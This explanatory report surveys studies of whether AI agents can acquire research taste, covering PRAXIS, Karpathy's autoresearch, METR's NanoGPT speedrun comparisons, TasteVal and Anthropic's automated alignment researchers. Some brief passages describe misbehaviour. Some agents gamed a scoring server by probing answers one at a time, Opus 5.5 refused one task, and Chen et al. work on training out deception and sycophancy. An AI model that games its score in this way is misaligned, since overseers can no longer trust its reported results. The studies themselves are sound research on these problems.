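For academic papers, stated criteria captured 64% of what the trained model could predict about prizes, 61% for conference acceptance and 58% for citations. In software, mathematics, law and journalism, the share was usually above 85%. When the trained model and the stated criteria favoured different papers, the model's choice was 4.4 times as likely to be the more cited one.

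Spangher and colleagues used four methods to search for good criteria. Because they may still have missed some, they estimated how much the undiscovered ones would add from how often the search was still finding new ones, much as ecologists estimate the size of animal populations. They also removed the influence of irrelevant clues such as text length. The gap remained, though they do not claim that it consists of tacit knowledge in Polanyi's or Collins's sense.

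If the same holds inside a laboratory, a model that learns research judgment from written guidelines will miss a good part of what the laboratory's researchers reward. It could learn more from their choices. Spangher and colleagues also find that the more a model of people's preferences emphasises stated criteria, the more of their unstated preferences it loses. So reducing researchers' judgment to a scoring guide could be a mistake, even if every item in the guide is correct.

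But the trained model learned what reviewers and readers like, and some of the preferences they cannot put into words may be prejudices. Two people who examined texts with an especially large gap often noticed clear writing or a surprise at the end. These may be good qualities in a paper, but they are a poor reason to use a month of computing time on an idea.

### Conventions hidden in code

Programmers' habits may be easier to recover, because a program either works with the rest of a project or does not. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) studies why agents that are good at general programming do badly in specialised projects. Its tasks come from 25 projects, including software for reinforcement learning and for making models more efficient, so the code is fairly similar to what an AI laboratory uses.

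An agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 19% of the tasks. When Jiang and colleagues gave it all the existing code that the correct solutions relied on, it completed only about 23%. Having the agent read the project and summarise what it had learned barely helped.

In one task, the agent had to write a function that set up a system for answering questions from documents. In this project, such a function must also add its language model to a shared directory, because later stages look for the model there. If they do not find it, they use a default model without reporting an error. No document stated this rule, and the agent's function ran smoothly but failed every test.

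Jiang and colleagues found no sign in the agent's reasoning that it had noticed a gap, and it did not search for the missing rule. The visitors to the laser laboratories Collins studied likewise could not ask about details they did not know existed. This is a serious problem for retrieval, which normally depends on the agent knowing what to look up.

PRAXIS, Jiang and colleagues' system, learns the conventions through practice. It deletes a working function from the project, and an agent tries to rewrite the function from a description. The system runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where their outputs differ. After up to three rounds of corrections, the agent writes notes on what it got wrong. PRAXIS attaches each note to the code it concerns and to related code elsewhere in the project. When an agent later opens that code, the note appears automatically.

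With these notes, the agent completed 42 of the 131 tasks (32%), compared with 25 without them and 36 for the best competing system. It completed 36 when it took notes from reading the code instead of practising, and 37 when it had to rely on an ordinary search for relevant notes. Those drops are only five or six tasks, so the contribution of each part is uncertain. The benefit also varied greatly between models. GPT-5.5 went from 16% to 43%, while Qwen3.6-Plus improved by less than 2 percentage points.

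Most of the knowledge PRAXIS recovers is better described as unrecorded than as tacit, the term Jiang and colleagues use, because an agent could write it down in a sentence once it had made the mistake. That is good news for a laboratory, whose code must contain many such rules. However, PRAXIS needs a working version of each function for comparison, so an agent can use it to learn how a laboratory does things now, but not whether the laboratory should do them differently.

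### Missing reasons and untried ideas

Researchers tend not to write down their reasons for a decision when everyone around them already knows them. A model can sometimes infer the reasons from many similar decisions, but different reasons can lead to the same decision. For example, a team may stop ten runs early because the runs are failing or because another team needs the chips. A model that learns only from the experiment tracker could conclude that the ideas being tested were bad, even if the runs were stopped to free up chips.

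Records also lack outcomes for anything the laboratory never tried. Banks have a similar problem when they use past loans to predict who will repay, because they never find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose researchers think of 1,000 ideas, run the 100 they like best and find that 30 work. A model can learn from the tracker how the 30 successes differ from the 70 failures, but it learns nothing about the other 900 ideas because they have no recorded outcomes. If the researchers have good taste, most of those 900 would have failed.

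The better a laboratory's researchers are at rejecting bad ideas, the fewer bad ideas its experiment tracker contains. A model trained on the outcomes recorded there might do well at ranking ideas that an experienced researcher would take seriously, but badly at sorting through thousands of suggestions from an agent, many of which no such researcher would have considered.

A laboratory could ask its researchers to rate the ideas they rejected, which would give the model their opinions but no results. It could also test a random sample of those ideas, which might be affordable for small experiments, especially if agents do the work. But a laboratory is unlikely to do a full-sized training run to test an idea that its researchers expect to fail.

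## Learning by running experiments on well-measured problems

An agent that runs its own experiments can learn things that nobody has written down. For example, it can find out that a setting makes no difference by changing it and comparing the results. This is easiest when each trial takes few resources and a single number shows whether the change helped, so most of the evidence comes from problems of that kind.

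### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, released autoresearch, a short program that lets an agent experiment unattended. A person writes instructions in a text file, and the agent edits the script that trains a small language model. programmerraja, in *Autoresearch*, describes the cycle:

1. The agent reads the instructions.
2. It thinks of a change that might help, such as giving the network ten layers.
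3. It edits the training script and saves the new version.
4. It trains the model for five minutes and reads the score.
5. If the score has improved, it keeps the change. If not, it restores the old script and logs the change as discarded.

The score is the model's prediction error on text outside its training data. Garry's List points out that this error, measured in bits per byte, does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens, so the agent can compare different designs fairly. The five-minute limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. It also favours changes that help within five minutes over changes that would help only in a longer run.

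Karpathy tried the method on nanochat, his project for training a small chatbot cheaply, which he had already spent months tuning by hand. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent tried some 700 changes in about two days and kept about 20. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, but the improvements also helped a 24-layer one. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

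adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, gives an example of what Karpathy had missed. The model uses value embeddings, learned numbers that feed information about each token into its layers. Researchers often regularise such numbers, which discourages them from fitting accidents of the training text, but nobody had done so here. No record could have told the agent about this oversight, because Karpathy did not know about it himself.

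The agent's log of discarded changes is useful too, because it preserves failed experiments that researchers seldom write up.

Software that tunes a model's settings has existed for many years, and Fortune (2026) reports that some critics thought Karpathy had only rediscovered an old idea. But a tuning program usually searches only the settings that somebody has listed, while an agent can rewrite any part of the script. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small model quickly. The agent wrote code for new parts of the network, some of which helped, and the time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Because the agent borrowed ideas as well as running experiments in that round, not all of the gain counts as rediscovery.

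Karpathy concludes that researchers should remove themselves from the process wherever an objective score exists. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he argues that researchers at the big laboratories trust their intuition too much. But he does not expect the same gains where results are hard to measure: "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse." The agent improved on months of his work, though this result also depended on human judgment, because he chose the score and the starting script.

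### Two years of records in the NanoGPT speedrun

Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in 77 steps. In April, METR (2026) published a study that classified each step by how obvious the idea was and where it came from.

Most of the speedup came from already published ideas. Ideas that contributors imported unchanged made training 6.7 times as fast, ideas they adapted added a factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented added a factor of 1.6, for a total speedup of roughly 31 times. The first 20 records included only one invention, the Muon optimizer, a method of updating a model's weights that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. After that, a third of the records came from inventions, because contributors were catching up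 with published research and increasingly had to think of something new.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated the ideas behind all four as shallow or moderate, but says recent human contributions picked at random look much the same. The agents' developers did not disclose how much computing power the agents used, how much human guidance they received or how many attempts failed.

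One of these agents, Station, discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months. Like the fault with the value embeddings in nanochat, this was a silent fault in code that experienced people had read many times. An agent may be good at finding such faults because it tests things people assume they have already dealt with.

### Comparing agents with people by cost

In July, METR (2026) used the speedrun to compare what agents and people achieve for the same money. It defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and people would produce the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it.

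To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors. They had spent about 142 hours on six records that together cut the training time by 9.8%, or around 14 hours for each 1%. After estimating the effort behind other records, METR settled on 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which it rounded to $2,500.

The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One record took 25 hours, 20 of them spent looking for a promising idea. For another, a contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and one worked. One contributor said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

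The code shows almost none of this effort. METR used a language model to estimate how many hours of work went into each record, mainly from the code and public discussion. The model's estimate for one small change was about 7 hours, but the contributor had spent 40, much of it reading papers and testing settings.

METR then gave six models 32 chips each and up to $10,000 to improve the March 2026 record. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5%, while people would have cut it by about 4% for the full $10,000. Its expenditure horizon was $3,300, the point at which it had gained about 1.3%, the same as people would have for that money. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300.

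Running an agent twice does not solve this problem if the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. METR compares such an agent to someone who picks apples only from the low branches. The agent makes quick progress at first, but a second run finds few improvements that the first one missed. GPT-5.5, for example, tried about 650 versions of its solution, most of which combined the same few settings in different ways.

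The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best models and would have accepted about 70% of them, but the acceptable changes accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. Some were too closely fitted to the competition. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of the target, which helps only someone who has such a target. The maintainer's favorite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the chips, which it made after timing the steps of the run.

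The dollar figures are rough. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The study also leaves out people and agents working together, which might be the best use of either.

In an earlier set of runs, METR started agents from a record set in November 2024. The agents seemed to rediscover later improvements, but Claude Opus 4.7 had learned about them from public text. It wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one from two records later. METR set these runs aside and used the 2026 starting point, where none of the models showed any knowledge of later records.

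### How TasteVal separates taste from programming

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) avoided this problem by inventing eight tasks and keeping them secret. A model with good ideas could still fail a research task because it writes bad code, so they divided the work between two agents to measure experimental taste on its own.

The model being tested acts as the *Researcher*. It describes an experiment in words, reads the report and decides what to try next, but it never writes or sees the code. A *Coder*, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment. The Coder is not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. Two monitoring models check the messages between the Researcher and the Coder. One rejects descriptions that are too vague or that specify the code in detail, and the other stops the Coder from adding research advice to its reports.

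The tasks include choosing training data, training language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn describe one task they did not use. In it, the Researcher must pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The Coder trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's prediction error, averaged equally across the languages. An equal share would be about 55 million tokens per language, but the pool contains only 12 million tokens of Zulu. The Researcher must decide whether to repeat the Zulu text four or five times or give Zulu a smaller share, and how strictly to filter out spam and menus.

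Each run has a budget of 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. The Researcher can run only one experiment at a time. It sees its score on one dataset, but its final result comes from a second dataset that it never sees.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts were paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two attempted each task, with the same Coder and budget but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The expert baseline is the best human attempt at each task, while a model's result is its average over six runs, so the comparison somewhat favours the experts.

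Experts had more trouble describing their experiments than Claude Opus 5.5 did. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of the experts' descriptions per run, compared with 0.5 of the model's, and three-quarters of the experts' rejections were for leaving out necessary details. People who usually write their own code may settle such details without stating them. Rejections used no computing time, and they became much rarer as the experts got used to the system.

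### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier:

expert's computing time to reach a given score / model's computing time to reach the same score

Suppose the best expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, and a model first reaches that score after 20 hours. The model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If a weaker model uses all 40 hours and finishes at 0.6, which the expert had reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The comparison always uses the final score of whichever did worse.

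Jaffe and Sherburn combine the results with a geometric mean, so a model with multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another averages 1. They compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5 rather than directly with the experts, because a direct comparison would give a model that easily beats the experts no credit for the size of its lead. They then convert the result into expert units, using models that they can compare with both Claude Opus 5 and the experts.

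| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 (0.24–1.11) | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
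| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because a model's multiplier can vary greatly between tasks, and there are only eight tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of them, but leaving that task out for every model hardly changes Opus 5.5's result.

The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. If that pace continued in frontier research, it would bring forward some forecasts of very capable AI. But the final scores show no such acceleration, having doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period.

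Part of the explanation may be that progress on a task usually slows down. In an invented example, an expert reaches a score of 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. Three successive models reach 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 after 40 hours each, so their multipliers are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. From the first model to the third, the final score rises by a quarter while the multiplier quadruples. A fast-growing multiplier therefore means that models need much less computing time to match an expert, but not that they find much better solutions.

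Opus 5.5 is also far cheaper, with an average run costing $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary and computing. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against cost, it did better than people at every budget they observed. The two curves never cross, so its expenditure horizon is undefined.

This looks very different from METR's result, partly because METR tested older models. But both studies tested Opus 4.8. It roughly matched the experts on TasteVal, yet on the speedrun it achieved less than half of what people would have for $10,000. TasteVal's tasks were new, so nobody had already found the easy improvements, whereas contributors had been working on the speedrun for almost two years. A frontier lab's main training recipe probably resembles the speedrun in this respect, so a model with a high multiplier on TasteVal might still do little to improve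 it.

### Telling a real gain from noise

Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts they reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much the score varied when only the random seed changed. They later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

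For example, suppose a researcher trains the same model five times with different seeds and gets losses of 3.300, 3.306, 3.296, 3.302 and 3.296. The average is 3.300, and the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is about 0.004. The researcher then tries a new learning rate once and gets 3.297. This improvement of 0.003 is smaller than the standard deviation, so a careful researcher ignores it. Someone who had trained the original model only once and got 3.306 would believe that the new learning rate had lowered the loss by 0.009.

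Testing many changes makes this worse. If 20 changes have no effect and the noise follows a bell curve, the best of them will seem to gain about 0.008 on average. A researcher who keeps the best result without repeating it will collect useless changes and may build later experiments on them. But repeats take time. If each run takes an hour, five runs to measure the noise use an eighth of TasteVal's budget.

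In METR's speedrun study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the runs. METR had told the agents to confirm promising solutions with eight runs each. That precaution against noise is easy to write down, so it hardly counts as tacit knowledge, but it is harder to write a rule for when a surprising result is worth another hour of computing.

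Fable 5.1 still did about as well as the experts, perhaps because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with little noise in the scoring. Its habit would presumably hurt its performance more on noisier problems.

Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually tested one change at a time. It cancelled 0.6 experiments per run, mostly because of bugs. The experts cancelled 5.4, so they were quicker to give up on an idea that was going badly.

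Models may pick up better habits by thinking for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. The computing time it needed to reach the same score fell by a factor of 1.38, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the improvement may be due to chance. Total cost rose by 53%.

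### Old ideas and new ones

None of this required much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and label 540 of the models' final submissions as *tuned* (an existing recipe with different settings), *composed* (a combination of known parts), *modified* (a change to a known part), or *invented* (containing a part not found in the literature). Fable 5 labeled none of them as invented, and it found no inventions among about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs, including experiments that failed.

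The experts did not invent anything either. Fable 5 labelled 20% of their submissions as tuned, 72% as composed and 8% as modified. With only 40 hours of computing, sticking to known methods may be sensible for anybody. METR estimates that in the NanoGPT speedrun, each 1% gain took about eight times as much work when it came from an invention as when it came from an idea copied from elsewhere. TasteVal therefore cannot show whether models would fall behind people once the known methods run out.

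On these tasks, better models combined and modified known methods more often. In runs with a multiplier below 0.5, most submissions only tuned an existing recipe, while in runs above 0.5, most combined and modified known methods.

### When the agent cannot see the score

Most of the studies give agents a reliable measure of progress, which researchers often lack. To see how much this helps, Jaffe and Sherburn changed four of the TasteVal tasks so that the Researcher knew a score existed but didn't know how it was calculated and never saw the results.

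This roughly halved the multiplier. For Opus 5 it fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and for Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the score while they worked, so the lower figures probably understate how the models would compare with people who couldn't.

Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly held back some of its own training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. Choosing a good test when nobody supplies one is an important part of research know-how. The newer model seems better at it, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

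### Predicting a result before running the experiment

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result may not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability in AI models on 1,173 experiments from four TasteVal tasks. They gave each model a description of the experiment and the earlier results from the same run, and asked it to predict the next score.

Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between earlier scores in that run. For example, if scores had been changing by 0.10 from one experiment to the next and a prediction was off by 0.04, the scaled error would be 0.4. Predicting the last score again gives an average scaled error of 0.61, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.56. Even a perfect predictor could not get below about 0.21, a limit they estimated by running 24 of the experiments nine times each with different seeds.

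The models have closed about half the distance between 0.61 and 0.21. Their average error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend continues, they will close 90% of the distance by around October 2030. This slow improvement suggests that better foresight is not the main reason the compute multiplier has recently grown so quickly. It also means agents will probably need to run many experiments for some years, even on small problems.

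### Whether this is taste or optimisation

These studies measure how well an agent can improve a given number, which is only part of research and perhaps not the part people mean by taste. METR acknowledges that much of AI research cannot easily be described as maximising an existing score. Jaffe and Sherburn say they do not measure whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, and that the models' progress has come mainly from "shallow and moderate optimization".

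The objection is stronger against autoresearch than against TasteVal. An agent that can make 700 attempts may succeed even with fairly poor judgment, as long as it keeps the good results. Opus 5.5 proposed only about 24 experiments per TasteVal run, half as many as the experts, so it had to choose them well. It could have put several training runs into each experiment, as Fable 5.1 did, but with 40 hours on one chip it still could not try everything.

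Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a similar success in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. Again, people had chosen and specified the problem.

Models do less well when they have to judge which project is worth doing. In Baig and colleagues' study of research proposals, even the best model agreed with experienced researchers less often than another researcher would be expected to. However, that study measured agreement with researchers' opinions, while TasteVal measures results.

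TasteVal's tasks are also much easier to check than most frontier research. Each needs only one chip, scoring typically takes less than ten minutes, and the Researcher does not have to coordinate with anyone. Jaffe and Sherburn think these features may make the models look better than they would in a frontier laboratory. But they also made little effort to get the best out of the models, and an expert's attempt cost about 30 times as much as one by Opus 5.5. They suspect that laboratories may not yet be training models specifically for experimental taste. A laboratory that wanted to could build many more such tasks, since each took about 30 hours to design and implement.

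## Open-ended projects and large training runs

In two parts of frontier research, an agent can't make many cheap attempts and score each one. Some projects have no agreed score, so the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. Some training runs are so expensive that a laboratory can afford to do each one only once.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied projects without a score. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper. It could not look up the findings or remember them from training, because the papers were not yet public. One or more of the paper's authors then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would.

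The first question, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was whether developers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second, from the University of Toronto, concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model can become less accurate when new data differ from the old, and its users may not learn the right answers until much later. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy dropped but not when the data changed in harmless ways.

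Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, rented chips for experiments, access to the web and several AI tools for reviewing drafts. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software bug, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked for clearer rewrites of the papers, but otherwise left the agents alone.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1. David Africa, who reviewed the first, complained that the agent had apparently hand-picked its five traits, which included "formal" and "cheerful". The agent had also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, which he thought might be circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none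 worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents did all the engineering, though. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

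Kirgis and colleagues identify five ways in which the agents failed:

1. They misjudged what a publishable paper needs. Both drew conclusions from small sets of examples that they had picked by hand or altered artificially.
2. They did not respond creatively to criticism. When the AI reviewers found basic faults, the agents added caveats and made narrower claims.
3. They did not start again when an approach failed. The agent working on tables dropped six approaches within 14 hours, then used the rest of its time to argue that the task was impossible.
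4. They managed time and money badly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
5. They lost track of instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them from the conference.

To check whether the agent software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It did better in one respect, finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted.

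### Which failures came from missing know-how

Some of these failures had little to do with research know-how. The page limit was in the instructions, and the agents could check their spending and the time at any point. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge time because they learned from text about people. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours but does not seem to realise it. Experienced researchers could not have taught the agents how fast they can work from their own research experience.

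The project on tables contains a clear case of unrecorded knowledge. Nguyen wrote in his review that he already knew from experience that the agent's signals don't work. A colleague in his group could have learned this by asking him. But the agent dropped all its approaches within 14 hours, about a tenth of the six days. Even if Nguyen had warned it, it would still have needed a better idea.

It is harder to say why the agent did not look for one. The rule that a researcher should abandon a failing approach is easy to state. The agent's own final review also included the main criticism, that six failed signals did not prove the task impossible, which is almost exactly Nguyen's objection. But the review listed it among many smaller complaints, and the agent treated them all as similarly important.

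Knowing which criticism is fatal is a part of research taste that experts might struggle to put into words, so this failure is the one most likely to come from missing tacit knowledge. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame a tendency to stick to an early belief.

Two projects are enough to show that an agent can do the engineering and still fail at the research, but they don't show how often this happens. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, though neither paper scored close to acceptance. Nobody gave a human researcher six days to answer the same questions, and the original authors had spent months on them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

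Opus 4.8 had roughly matched human experts on TasteVal, where it could see a score, so not having one may have hurt it here. But these projects were also longer and required a finished paper. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. They add that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research. If most of it consists of improving known scores, agents could speed up a laboratory a great deal even if they kept failing at conference papers.

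### When people choose the problem and the score

Agents look far more capable once people have turned a problem into a number. In Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong project at Anthropic, the problem was how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model played the part of the human supervisor and a larger one the part of the AI. The agents had to train the larger model well using only the smaller one's unreliable answers. Their score was the share of the performance gap that they recovered:

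(trained model's score − weak supervisor's score) / (best achievable score − weak supervisor's score)

The "best achievable score" is the larger model's score when it is trained on correct answers. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the best achievable score is 80%, and the trained model scores 75%, the agents have recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison is not quite even, because the agents worked for 800 hours in total and could fit their methods to the test by submitting answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some cheated, for example by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to find the correct answers. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected.

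People had already done much of the work that needs judgment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the researchers deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score. They also gave each agent a different starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Agents without these hints soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers.

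The best method also worked on new datasets, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by only half a point, which could easily be noise. Wen and colleagues partly blame their simple implementation, and they tried only one idea. But they also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

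Anthropic suggests that generating many ideas might make up for a lack of taste. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more evidence for this. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten faults out of small models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. For seven of the faults, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety also proposed methods, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours.

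Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers each submitted an idea and could not improve it after seeing the results, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also probably partly due to luck. Anthropic reports that the human ideas for reducing deception closed 20% of the gap to a perfect score, averaged over all the ideas, compared with 85% for the agents, but the agents' figure covers only the best method from each run.

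If the agents worked at an even pace, they tried at least 20 methods in those 6.4 hours, while people supplied about four ideas per fault. So the result is better evidence for the value of repeated attempts than for the quality of the agents' individual ideas.

In a second test in the same study, more directly relevant to know-how, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. All the agents could read a survey of published methods, so on these problems an experienced researcher's suggestion gave no noticeable benefit beyond public knowledge and repeated testing.

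### How many trials a budget buys

Each of those trials needed only about half an hour of training on one chip. Assuming for simplicity that all chips are equally fast, a laboratory with a million chip-hours could run two million trials of that size. SmolLM3 used 384 chips for nearly a month, or about 250,000 chip-hours, so a million chip-hours would be enough for only four such runs and almost certainly not enough to train one frontier model.

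With two million trials, a researcher whose ideas work once in a thousand attempts would still find about 2,000 that work. With four, judgment matters much more. If a researcher's ideas work one time in ten, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

For a researcher whose ideas work half the time, it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

Laboratories test ideas on small models first and combine the successful ones in a large run, but the small results can mislead. Wen and colleagues found that some methods mostly failed on their small models because the models weren't capable enough, and think the same methods might work on larger ones. An idea can also stop helping as a model grows, for instance if it teaches a small model something that a large one learns anyway. Some faults show up only in longer runs; the SmolLM3 team's small trials, for example, didn't reveal its random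 seed error.

Even researchers at a frontier laboratory get few chances to learn which small-scale results will carry over to large training runs. Someone who has spent five years at a company that trains two flagship models a year has seen at most ten such runs. An AI agent could study the records of all ten in an afternoon, but it would still have only ten cases to learn from.

Scale is less of an obstacle in the later stages of training, which a laboratory can repeat more cheaply. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the originals. In another test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated safety audit. The released Opus 4.8, after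 Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. The agent used the same audit to guide its search, which probably inflated its score, but the result is still much more encouraging than the earlier trial on Sonnet 4.

Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each test would take far longer. They suggest training models to predict which ideas will succeed and finding short tests that predict long-term results.

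### Scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer

Calculation can replace some of the experience of watching large runs. A *scaling law* is a formula that researchers fit to small runs to predict the results of larger ones. A common form is

L = E + a × C^(−b),

where L is the model's loss, C is the amount of computing used in training, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. Researchers estimate E, a and b from the small runs.

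In this invented example, a team compares two training recipes. The table gives the reducible loss, L − E. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers this loss by 10% with recipe A (b ≈ 0.046) and by 8% with recipe B (b ≈ 0.036).

| Computing used | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.874 |
| 100 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| 1,000 | 0.729 | 0.740 |
| 10,000 | 0.656 | 0.681 |

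A team that tested only the smallest size would choose B and end up with a worse large model. If it ran both recipes at the first three sizes, it could see B's lead shrinking and work out that A would do better at full size, even if no one on the team had seen a similar gain disappear before. Those six runs use 222 units of computing, just over 2% of one full-sized run.

But small errors can reverse the prediction. If B's loss really fell by 9% with each tenfold increase, B would still be slightly ahead at the largest size.

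Fitting the formula correctly also takes know-how. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a laboratory with ten times as much computing should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. They noted that the OpenAI team had used the same schedule for lowering the learning rate in all its runs, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Using their own rule, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model that beat DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, which had taken the same amount of computing to train. Experts had missed an important detail, but once Hoffmann and colleagues published it, any model could learn it from public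 text.

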